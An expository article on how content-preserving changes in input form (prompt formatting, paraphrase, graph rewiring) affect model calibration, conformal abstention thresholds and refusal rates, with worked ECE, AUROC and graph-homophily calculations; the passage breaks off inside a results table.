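# When the form of an input changes but its content does not: effects on model confidence and refusals

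## Form, content and confidence: the terms and the measures

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can receive the same question in more than one form. For example, one person might ask who was the first president of the United States, list three candidates (Barack Obama, George Washington, Michael Jackson) with a letter before each name, and ask for a letter. Another might ask the same question and list the same three names without letters, and ask for a name.

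When the form of an input changes but its content does not, people who rely on language models need a model's confidence to still indicate how far to trust its answer, and they need a model that refuses a harmful request to still refuse it, but neither is guaranteed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared several layouts for multiple-choice questions on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. With lettered options, the confidence of the largest models closely matched their accuracy, and the layout mattered for getting that match. One likely reason is that each letter is a single token (a word or piece of a word, the unit of text a model processes and produces), whereas an option's written-out name may take several.

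*Distribution shift* is any mismatch between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives later. The content may differ, as when users ask harder questions or raise new topics. A *structural shift* is a change in the form of an input (its format, length or number of conversational turns) that is meant to leave the content the same. For models that read graphs, which are networks of items joined by links, the form includes the links, so a structural shift can change the links without changing the items.

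The cleanest way to study a structural shift is to test the same model on a *content-preserving pair*, which is two inputs that carry the same information in different forms. If a model does worse on a new set of questions, the new questions may just be harder. The two inputs in a pair are equally difficult, so a change in confidence must come from the form. This inference holds only if the content stayed the same, which is hard to ensure.

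### Holding the content fixed

In one variant of their multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell a good deal and calibration got worse, with even the largest model biased against the new option. The edit removes a candidate answer, and where that candidate was right, it changes which option is correct. The researchers acknowledge that it can also make some questions ambiguous or impossible, namely those that ask for the best of several imperfect options. The drop therefore mixes an effect of form with an effect of content. Adding a list of options to a bare question also changes both, because it gives the model the information that Washington is one of three possibilities.

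A common approach is to keep the facts and change the words. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) requires the rewritten text to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. Its rewrites swap in synonyms or alter the grammar, for instance from active to passive. A language model does the rewriting, so somebody has to check the result. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrase, and agreement that the meaning was preserved exceeded 92% on each of four datasets. The pairs had already passed a filter that required every automatic judge to agree.

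Less careful rewriting preserves meaning less well, to a degree that depends on the type of change. In a test of *perturber* (2026), a software service that rewrites prompts, a separate language model judged whether 313 pairs still meant the same. Formatting changes and padding scored 1.00, changes to individual words scored 0.74, and all the types supposed to preserve meaning averaged 0.67. Changes meant to alter the content scored 0.15, so the judge was not approving everything. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) reports human checks of prompts with three levels of typing errors. The core content was intact in 88.3% of prompts at the lowest level, 76.7% at the middle one and 63.3% at the highest. A fall in accuracy at the highest level therefore shows little about form, because more than a third of the prompts no longer have the same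 content. As a precaution, *Brittlebench* (2026), a test suite built from four groups of prompt changes, uses three expert annotators in addition to an automatic judge to check the riskiest changes, such as typos and words run together.

*Padding* is text added around a task that does not change what the task asks. It looks safer because the perfect score above suggests that it leaves the meaning alone, but *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) found that irrelevant information added to arithmetic problems worsened the results of every prompting technique it tested. The failure probably comes partly from the model and partly from the padding. If a problem about the price of apples also gives the shopper's age, the arithmetic is the same, but anyone who has sat a school exam expects the numbers in a problem to matter, so the age seems relevant. In a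 related test on long passages, telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information improved their results, which fits this explanation. A paragraph of unrelated text placed before the problem does not imply that it is relevant. How strictly the content stays fixed therefore depends on where the padding goes and what it is about.

The strictest control fixes the answer as well as the question. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) take an answer that a model has already given, keep the label that marks it right or wrong, and measure the model's probability for that answer while changing only the text before it. The method is somewhat artificial because the model wrote the answer in only one of these contexts and might never have written it in the others.

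Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, keep the question word for word, reword only the instruction around it in ten ways ("answer the question", "provide an answer to the question"), and compare confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. This excludes wordings that changed the answer, and confidence may have been least steady in those cases. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewordings with an identical meaning are hard to construct for every question, so their test covers only mild changes.

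### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers use at least four measures of a language model's confidence, which capture different quantities. Changing the form of an input can affect each one through a different mechanism.

*Token confidence* comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of an answer. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that an answer does not score low just because it is long. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its token confidence is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Each probability depends on all the preceding text, so changing the form of the input can change the token confidence even if the content stays the same.

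*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states when prompted, for instance as a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 after its best guess. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals. However, the stated number is generated text and need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

*Self-consistency* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If a model answers a question ten times and writes "Washington" eight times, its self-consistency is 0.8. Measuring it for longer answers requires a way to decide whether two answers agree. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) had the model itself make that comparison. They also note that agreement among samples cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

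*P(True)* is the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and its own proposed answer, offer "True" and "False" as lettered options, and read the probability on the letter for "True". The measure did poorly without worked examples in the prompt, with values close to 50% for typical answers, and was much better calibrated with them. The questions and proposed answers were the same in both cases, but worked examples add information about the task, so the two prompts do not have exactly the same content.

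### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every possible level of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence (bins) and compare averages. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

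ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, and some work on dialogues groups answers by how much information the model has received.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers the same 100 in a new format, and gets the same 69 right both times. Its ECE can change even though its accuracy does not.

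| Form | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Original | 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Reformatted | 0.9 | 100 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

In the original form, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. After reformatting, all the answers fall in one bin and ECE is 0.21. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no change, but a user who acts on the stated 90% confidence is now wrong about three times as often as that confidence implies.

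A confidence score can also have a low ECE and still be useless. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and an estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. Half the answers were right on average, so the estimator's ECE was 0.00, even though its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second measure, *AUROC*, tests for that distinction. It is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5, the constant estimator's score, is no better than guessing.

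In the example of the 100 questions, AUROC is about 0.58 in the original form, so confidence ranked the answers only weakly even before reformatting. After reformatting, AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. If a new format instead lowered every confidence by 0.1 and kept the order, ECE would change but AUROC would not. A change in AUROC is more serious than a change in ECE because it means the form has changed how confidence ranks the answers, and no uniform correction of the scores can undo that.

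### Temperature scaling

The standard uniform correction is *temperature scaling*. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, which developers choose using a set of labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, making the model less confident. The option with the highest score stays highest, so the answers do not change. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

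Kadavath and colleagues found a similar result with a language model that they had tuned on human ratings of its replies. The tuned model looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. This gives some hope that one correction can work for many kinds of input.

Guo and colleagues state, however, that the method assumes the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that, across image and text classifiers, confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy as the shift in distribution grew, and temperatures fitted on unshifted data did not keep confidence well calibrated under shift. Their text experiment changed the content by using newsgroup topics that were missing from the training data, so it does not show what a change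 of form alone would do.

Suppose each question in the worked example has two options. A temperature of 2 then takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.6 becomes about 0.55. This lowers ECE in the original form from 0.09 to about 0.02, which is close to ideal. On the reformatted questions, the same temperature lowers ECE from 0.21 to 0.06, about three times the error left in the original form, on which the temperature was chosen. AUROC on the reformatted questions is still 0.5.

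### Thresholds for answering or abstaining

Many systems use a confidence threshold to decide whether to answer. When confidence falls below the threshold, the system abstains, for instance by saying that it does not know. *Conformal risk control* is a method of choosing this threshold, and it comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced the general method in *Conformal Risk Control*, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied it to false answers from language models.

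The developer first picks an error budget α, say 0.20, and collects n labelled examples. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the examples that the system would answer and get wrong. Call that count k. The method takes the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system gets the next question wrong. The method guarantees that, on average, the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. This chance is calculated over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that always abstains would meet the guarantee, so abstentions should be tracked too.

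We can apply this to the 100 questions in their original form, trying thresholds in steps of 0.1. At 0.6, the system answers every question and makes 31 errors, which gives 32/101, or about 0.32, and is over budget. At 0.7, it answers only the 60 questions with confidence 0.9 and makes 15 errors, which gives 16/101, or about 0.16, so we set the threshold at 0.7. Reformatting the questions changes neither the model nor its accuracy, but every confidence is now 0.9. The system therefore answers all 100 questions and gets 31 wrong, against a budget of 20.

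The guarantee did not prevent this because it assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the labelled examples and the new question would make no statistical difference. Given the whole collection of n + 1 cases, the new one is then equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is the average over the collection, which the threshold keeps under α. A question in a new format is not exchangeable with the labelled examples, so the proof does not cover it, and real systems do fail in this situation. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), for example, a threshold set under one prompt template failed to keep the loss within its limit under another.

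Statisticians can relax the condition. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that drift or change abruptly. For mild shifts, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends giving more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new inputs.

That weighting can miss structural shifts, as *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows. Its experiments keep the question the same and add social pressure to agree with others. They use conformal prediction, the parent method, which outputs a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Under pressure, three of four models fell short of that rate even when each had its own calibration. The weighting had no effect because it compared only the questions, which were identical, so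 every weight was 1. Calibrating on pressured inputs restored coverage to 90.0% and cut the rate at which the system acted on a wrong answer from 12.1% to 2.6%. This is an imperfect test of pure form, since the opinion of others is a kind of evidence, but the problem applies to any correction based only on an input's content, because it cannot detect a change that leaves the content the same.

### Refusals

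The *refusal rate* is the share of requests, usually harmful ones, that a model declines. Researchers send a fixed set of requests, classify each reply as declining or complying, and count the refusals. A model should decline harmful requests but answer harmless ones, so a model that declined everything would score perfectly on a test with only harmful requests. To test a structural shift, researchers send the same requests in two forms and compare the refusal rates.

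A refusal is a behaviour, not a probability. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison has made no claim that could be true or false, so there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence and no ECE to compute. If it declines in 17 of 20 trials, the 85% is a measured frequency of the behaviour, and the aim is 100% rather than agreement with some other number. Refusals also differ from the abstentions of the previous pages. A system abstains when its score on a question that would be fine to answer falls below a threshold that somebody set, whereas a model refuses because its training has made it decline requests of a certain kind, however well it knows the answer.

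Calibration and refusal are therefore separate outcomes, and the same change in form may affect one, both or neither. A long preamble could leave a model's confidence on trivia questions as well calibrated as before, yet lead it to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise decline. It could also worsen calibration without affecting refusals. Fixing one problem does not automatically fix the other. Even if temperature scaling reduced ECE to zero, it would not restore lost refusals, because it does not change the model's answers.

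## Graphs whose links change

For a simple enough model, algebra alone shows how changing a graph's links opens a gap between confidence and accuracy. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derived a formula that gives the size and direction of this gap from a few properties of the old and new graphs. However, links often carry information about the items they join, so changing them may change the input's content as well as its form.

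### How a graph neural network uses links

A *graph neural network* classifies an item using the features of its *neighbours*, the items linked to it. For example, the items might be research papers linked by citations, and the task might be to tell biology papers from physics papers. Each paper has one feature, a number computed from its vocabulary that is around +1 for biology and −1 for physics. The simplest network averages the numbers of a paper's neighbours and multiplies the average by a constant to get a score. A positive score means biology, and a score further from zero means higher confidence. Averaging helps because a single paper's vocabulary is a noisy guide to its field, and much of the noise cancels out over many papers.

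If a biology paper links to eight biology papers and two physics papers, the average of the linked papers' numbers is about 0.6. If its links change to six biology papers and four physics papers, the average drops to about 0.2, although every paper in the database still has the same number.

The average over a paper's neighbours depends on *homophily*, the share of links that join two items of the same class. For this paper, homophily has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. At 0.5, same-class and other-class neighbours cancel out and the average is about zero. Below 0.5, the average points to the wrong class.

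When homophily falls, the network's scores fall too, so its confidence drops a little. This drop is too small because the network still converts scores into confidence as it did on the old graph, where a score of the same size was stronger evidence.

### Deriving the formula

Bahi assumes two equally common classes. An item's feature is +r in one class and −r in the other, plus normally distributed noise with variance v. Each item has d links, and each link leads to an item of the same class with probability h, called the homophily.

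For an item in the positive class, the average over its neighbours then has mean (2h − 1)r and variance (4h(1 − h)r² + v)/d. The first part of the variance comes from which neighbours the item happens to have, and the second from noise in their features. Both shrink as the number of links grows, and with many links the average is close to normally distributed.

The network multiplies this average by a constant a to get the score t. Scores are therefore normally distributed around +m for one class and −m for the other, with the same variance s² for both:

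m = a(2h − 1)r

s² = a²(4h(1 − h)r² + v)/d

The network turns a score into a confidence using the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A score of 2 gives a confidence of 88%.

How often is the network right when the score is t? If t is positive, the network picks the positive class. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the odds that this is correct as the height of the positive class's bell curve at t, divided by the height of the other one:

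e^(−(t − m)²/2s²) / e^(−(t + m)²/2s²) = e^(2mt/s²)

The t² and m² terms cancel, which leaves only the product of m and t. Odds of e^x correspond to a probability of σ(x), so

accuracy = σ(κt), where κ = 2m/s².

The network's confidence is σ(t) and its true probability of being right is σ(κt). The network is calibrated if κ is 1, over-confident if κ is below 1, and under-confident if κ is above 1. Its true odds of being right are the odds implied by its confidence, raised to the power κ. Temperature scaling divides every score by T, so setting T to 1/κ corrects the error exactly.

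The last step brings in the two graphs. Suppose a developer calibrated the network on the original (source) graph, which had homophily h. Then κ was 1 there, and this fixes the constant a. If the network now runs on a new (target) graph with homophily h′, inserting that value of a gives

κ = (2h′ − 1)(1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ) / ((2h − 1)(1 + 4h′(1 − h′)ρ)).

Here ρ = r²/v is the signal-to-noise ratio of the features. The table shows the results for a source homophily of 0.8 and ρ = 1.

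| Target homophily | κ | Accuracy at 88% confidence | Correct temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 88% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 77% | 1.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 64% | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | none |
| 0.4 | −0.28 | 36% | none |

At a target homophily of 0.6, for example, the first factors give 0.2/0.6, or a third, because the signal in the average is a third of what it was. The factors that contain ρ lower this to 0.28, because the mix of neighbours also varies more. The signal-to-noise ratio makes only a modest difference. Whatever its value, κ stays between 0.22 and 0.33 in this example. (Bahi remarks that κ reduces to (2h′ − 1)/(2h − 1) when the features are noiseless. The formula actually gives that result at the opposite extreme, when they are almost pure noise.)

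In the last row, the network is right less often than a coin flip would be. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because dividing a score by a positive number never changes its sign.

### The number of links

Bahi describes the formula as independent of degree, the number of links an item has, but this is true only if items have the same degree in both graphs. By Bahi's lemma, the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the degree, so κ grows in proportion to d. In the last step of the derivation, d cancels only because it is the same for the source and the target. If the degree changes, the formula needs an extra factor of target degree divided by source degree.

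If a database loses half its links at random, its homophily stays the same, so the published formula predicts no change. But κ falls to 0.5, and predictions made with 88% confidence are now 73% accurate. The effect also depends on how homophily falls. Suppose an item has 30 links, 24 of them within its class, so its homophily is 0.8. Adding ten links to the other class lowers homophily to 0.6 and κ to 0.37, and accuracy at 88% confidence is then 68%. Removing 15 links within the class also lowers homophily to 0.6, but κ falls to 0.14 and accuracy to 57%.

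*HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026) derives the correct temperature for a closely related model, in which an item's own feature is included in the average. For two classes, this temperature is proportional to 1/(1 + d(2h − 1)), so it still depends on the degree d, and more links require a lower temperature, as the lemma implies. Bahi's formula for networks that include an item's own feature also contains d, but again assumes that d is the same for both graphs. Including the item's own feature makes the network slightly more robust. With 20 links per item and a target homophily of 0.6, κ is 0.32 instead of 0.28.

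Degree also varies within a graph. In a citation graph, for example, some papers have three citations and others have hundreds. If the constant a suits items with 20 links, an item with 10 links has a κ of 0.5 and an item with 40 has a κ of 2. The network can therefore be over-confident about some items and under-confident about others even when no links have changed.

### Tests in simulation and on real graphs

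Bahi first tested the formula on simulated graphs with a source homophily of 0.8 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. ECE grew from 0.004 to 0.25 as the target homophily moved away from the source, and the correct temperature brought it back to 0.02 or less. Over a wider range of settings, the formula's predicted temperature differed by 0.11 on average from the one that best fitted the labelled target data. The simulated graphs obey the assumptions of the derivation, so these results mostly confirm the algebra, but they also show that the normal approximation is good enough at around 20 links per item.

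The real-data tests used five public graphs with homophily from 0.05 to 0.84 and up to 18 classes. The main test added random noise to the features and left the links unchanged. This fairly tests the general theory, which predicts that extra noise raises s² without changing m and so always pushes the network towards over-confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy moved in that direction on all five graphs, and on roman-empire it went from 7 points of under-confidence to 57 points of over-confidence. But features are the clearest example of an item's content, so this test provides little evidence about structural shifts.

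In a smaller experiment, Bahi rewired a growing share of the links, and calibration worsened on several graphs. The clearest example is minesweeper, a graph of the computer game's board in which each cell is linked to the cells around it and the task is to find the mines. With 75% of the links rewired, ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.14. Rewiring had little effect on two other graphs, questions and tolokers. Bahi's explanation is that most items in these two graphs belong to one class, so even random links usually join items of the same class and homophily barely changes.

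The minesweeper result does not fit this explanation. A fifth of the cells hold mines, and their positions are random, so two cells picked at random share a class with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That is also the graph's homophily before rewiring. If the new links join random cells, homophily should hardly change, yet this is the graph where calibration got clearly worse. The features are a likelier cause. For many cells, the feature is the number of mines in the adjacent cells, and after rewiring, that number no longer describes the linked cells.

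When Bahi fitted a single temperature on labels from the changed graph, it repaired calibration on all five graphs in both the noise test and the rewiring test. ECE was at most 0.024 with noisy features and at most 0.03 after rewiring. However, with two classes a temperature doesn't change AUROC, so confidence is no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Recalibrating without labels

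Labels are usually unavailable for a changed graph, and a temperature chosen on the old graph may no longer fit. Bahi's method, STAC, estimates the network's accuracy on the new graph and chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals that estimate. It estimates accuracy in two ways and uses the lower result. The first way is to count the items whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the old graph. The second is to run the network several times with small changes to the features and links and measure how often the runs agree.

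On simulated graphs this worked fairly well. In one test, feature noise had cut accuracy to 61%. STAC reduced ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, while a temperature fitted on the source graph only reached 0.191. The results on the five real graphs with noisy features were much worse:

| Graph | Homophily | ECE, no correction | STAC | Temperature from old graph | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
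| roman-empire | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Using STAC was worse than doing nothing on every one of these graphs. On amazon-ratings, STAC estimated the network's accuracy at 81% when it was 38%, then set average confidence to match the estimate. This made ECE at least 0.43, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Agreement between runs is a poor guide to accuracy here because, like self-consistency, it doesn't reveal mistakes that recur in every run.

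Bahi reports the failure and names estimating accuracy without labels as the main unsolved problem. One alternative is to put an estimate of the new homophily directly into the formula, for example by counting how often the network assigns linked items to the same class. This estimate would probably be too high, because averaging over neighbours makes the network's representations of linked items more similar. The formula would then tend to understate the network's over-confidence.

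### Distorted and divided graphs

Before the formula, most of the evidence was experimental. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (2021) found that graph neural networks are usually under-confident on the kind of data they trained on, whereas most modern networks are over-confident. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that confidence grew as perturbations moved the features further from the training data, and pointed out that this is compatible with the earlier finding because the two concern different data. A network can start out under-confident and become over-confident as its inputs change.

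Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, tested a change of graph structure using handwritten digits. They divided each image into patches, made each patch an item and linked it to the nearest other patches. The network had to classify the whole graph as one of the ten digits. It trained only on upright digits. The researchers then rotated the images before building the graphs, which produced different patches and links.

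When digits were rotated by 10 degrees, a standard network had an accuracy of 91.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.059. At 40 degrees, its accuracy was 67.9% and its ECE was 0.245. If the calibration errors were all due to overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 98% to 92% while accuracy fell by 24 points. Temperature scaling fitted on upright digits hardly helped, and ECE at 40 degrees was still 0.233. A graph transformer, which is a more expressive architecture, was better calibrated than the standard network at small rotations but worse at 35 and 40 degrees.

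Their remedy, G-ΔUQ, trains the network using random reference points, called anchors. The network receives an anchor and the difference between the input's representation and that anchor, instead of the representation itself. At test time, the network classifies each input with ten different anchors, and the method lowers the confidence if the predictions vary a lot. This reduced ECE at 40 degrees from 0.245 to 0.162, though the result varied widely between training runs. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 63.6%. Combining several networks trained this way reduced ECE to 0.114, which is still a substantial error, and the method requires retraining at least part of the network.

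The experiment only partly holds content fixed. The team stopped at 40 degrees because a strongly rotated 6 can look like a 9. In an earlier version of the paper, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023) rotated digits by up to 180 degrees and still described the shift as preserving the labels, which is clearly wrong for 6 and 9. Even a small rotation redraws the patches, so the items change along with the links.

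The 2024 paper also includes a citation network in which the test papers differ from the training papers in their number of links. In the harder of two versions, ECE was 0.348 for a standard network and 0.141 for one with anchors. This is consistent with the earlier point about degree, although the comparison uses different papers rather than the same papers with different links. A flexible correction can worsen calibration when it is fitted on data that differ from the test data. Adding one that sets a separate temperature for each item, fitted on papers like those in training, raised the anchored network's ECE from 0.141 to 0.308.

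The main benchmark for structural shifts on graphs is also limited because it compares different items, rather than the same item with different links. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) divides the items of one graph by a structural property, trains models on one half and tests them on the most different part of the other. The property is popularity (how important an item is in the network of links), locality (how close it is to a chosen central item) or density (how many of its neighbours have links to each other).

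Across eight graphs, accuracy dropped by an average of 4.4% for popularity, 13.6% for locality and 5.5% for density. The AUROC for using the network's uncertainty to tell unfamiliar items from familiar ones was 0.81 for popularity and 0.86 for locality, but only 0.52 for density. For density, it was below 0.5 on four graphs, which means the network was more certain about the unfamiliar items. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of standard graph neural networks, which cannot count triangles, the pattern formed when neighbours are linked. If a network cannot detect a structural change at all, there is no reason for its confidence to change. The benchmark does not measure calibration, so it cannot show how far confidence and accuracy diverged.

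### One temperature or many

Bahi proves that if κ is the same for every item, one temperature is the best possible correction and separate temperatures for each item can only do harm. This condition is hard to meet because items differ in degree and in local homophily, the share of an item's links that stay within its class. In *HoTS*, Tae and colleagues prove that if two items have the same scores but different local homophily, and therefore need different temperatures, no correction based on the scores alone can be optimal. The two theorems are compatible, and the disagreement is about which situation real graphs are in.

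*What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022) had already reported a partial correlation between an item's local homophily and its relative confidence level. The method in *HoTS* uses this connection by training a small additional network to estimate each item's local homophily and giving items with low estimates a higher temperature. Across 18 datasets, average ECE was 11.43% without correction, 6.04% with a single temperature and 4.79% with *HoTS*.

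Nearly three quarters of the improvement over a single temperature comes from three graphs of university web pages, where ECE fell from about 20% to about 15%. On several others, including roman-empire, a single temperature did better. *HoTS* also barely improves ranking in practice. If a system keeps only the 70% of items with the highest confidence, its accuracy is 73.81% with *HoTS* and 73.73% with a single temperature. Because Tae and colleagues fit their method on labelled items from the same graph, these results do not show how well it would work if the links changed.

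Still, Bahi's good results with a single temperature may hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a bin of answers at 88% confidence contains equal numbers of items with a κ of 0.28 and items with a κ of 1.61. Their accuracies are 64% and 96%, or 80% on average. A temperature that lowers the confidence to 80% makes the bin look calibrated, but the confidence is 16 points too high for the first group and 16 points too low for the second. ECE cannot detect this because it groups answers only by confidence. A better test would compute ECE separately for items with high and low homophily, or with many and few links.

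Another approach is to repair the graph without adjusting the confidence scores. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) predicts which links in a new graph join items of the same class, then gives those links more weight or, in graphs where most links stay within a class, removes the others. The aim is to make an already trained network more accurate. By Bahi's formula, the repair would also change the network's calibration. If it raised homophily from 0.6 to 0.9, a network calibrated at 0.8 would go from over-confident to under-confident, unless the loss of links offset the change.

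### Do changed links leave the content the same?

In most of these graphs, a model should probably be less confident when homophily is lower. At a homophily of 0.8, biology papers link to a biology paper with probability 0.8 and physics papers do so with probability 0.2, so such a link multiplies the odds that a paper is about biology by four. At 0.6, the same link multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Even an ideal reader who knew exactly how the graph was generated should be less sure of the paper's field in the second case.

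In Bahi's model, this accounts for the entire effect. If the number of links is fixed, κ differs from 1 exactly when homophily has changed, meaning that a link has become stronger or weaker evidence. If the number of links changes, so does the amount of evidence. The formula therefore describes a change in information that the network does not adjust for, and the two graphs do not strictly have the same content.

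A paper on cell biology is still about cell biology when a database loses half its citations, but a model classifying the paper has less information about its topic. The model should therefore be less confident, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. This matters to users because they see the same paper, but the model's confidence no longer indicates the same chance that its answer is right.

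A strict pair of graphs would have different links but the same evidence. One way to build such a pair is to replace each neighbour with another item of the same class and similar features, so that every item keeps the same number of links and the same mix of neighbours. The formula then predicts no change in calibration. An even stricter pair would differ only in how the items are numbered or in the order the links are listed. A network that averages over neighbours gives the same output for both versions, because an average does not depend on order. Language models have no such guarantee, because they read their input as a sequence.

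## Prompts whose formatting changes

A language model reads every colon, capital letter and line break in its input, including those that carry no information. Here is one question in three formats from *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods for making models less sensitive to such details:

```
Question: Is "garden" the longest word in "the garden was quiet"? Answer:
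```

```
QUESTION
Is "garden" the longest word in "the garden was quiet"?
ANSWER
```

```
question -- Is "garden" the longest word in "the garden was quiet"? answer --
```

These prompts differ only in their separators, capitals and spacing, so any two of them are about as close in content as two different prompts can be. Relabelling a question's options from A and B to 1 and 2 preserves the content slightly less strictly, because it changes what the model has to write.

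### Accuracy across formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem. They found that the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between two formats of the same task. This was the largest gap rather than a typical one, and the model is now more than three years old.

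Seleznyov and colleagues tested newer models with the same kinds of formatting change. They varied six components, such as the capitalisation of the word "question", the separator after it and the brackets around option labels. The possible values for these components allow roughly 100,000 combinations, of which they compared ten on each task. The 52 tasks were all multiple choice or classification, with up to 1,000 questions each, and every prompt contained two solved examples in the same format as the question. The main measure was the *spread*, the difference in accuracy between a task's best and worst format. Testing more formats would probably reveal larger spreads.

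The team tested several remedies on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares three of them with ordinary prompting.

| Method | What it does | Effect on spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Removes the model's average preference for each answer | Smaller on 6 of 8 models | Higher on all 8 |
| Template Ensembles | Averages answer probabilities over five formats | Smaller on 4 of 8 | Lower |
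| Fine-tuning on several formats | Trains a small set of added weights | Smaller on 1, larger on 1 | Much higher |

Batch Calibration works on a batch of questions that share the same possible answers. For each answer, it averages the log-probability over the batch and subtracts this average from the answer's log-probability on each question. Suppose a format pushes a model towards "yes", so that its odds for "yes" are typically 3 to 1. On a question where the odds are only 2 to 1, the corrected odds are 2 to 3, and the answer becomes "no".

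This correction assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, the model's preference for "yes" is knowledge, and the method removes that preference. Seleznyov and colleagues built test sets with this imbalance, and performance fell more with Batch Calibration than with any other method. Batch Calibration also differs from calibration in the sense of matching confidence to accuracy. It changes a model's answers, which temperature scaling never does. The team tested only those answers, not the model's confidence in them.

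Fine-tuning produced the most accurate models, but mainly because it used labelled examples from the same tasks. Training on the same content in many formats did little to make the models less sensitive to format. Adding a training term that rewarded identical outputs for two formats made the spread across formats even larger. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. These results come from a light form of fine-tuning, and heavier training might do better.

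### Voting over formats

The team then tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the 52 tasks. Users of such models often cannot see the probabilities that most of the remedies need, so the team replaced averaging with a majority vote, which needs only the answers.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary prompting | 56.3% | 16.1 |
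| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary prompting | 60.5% | 19.0 |
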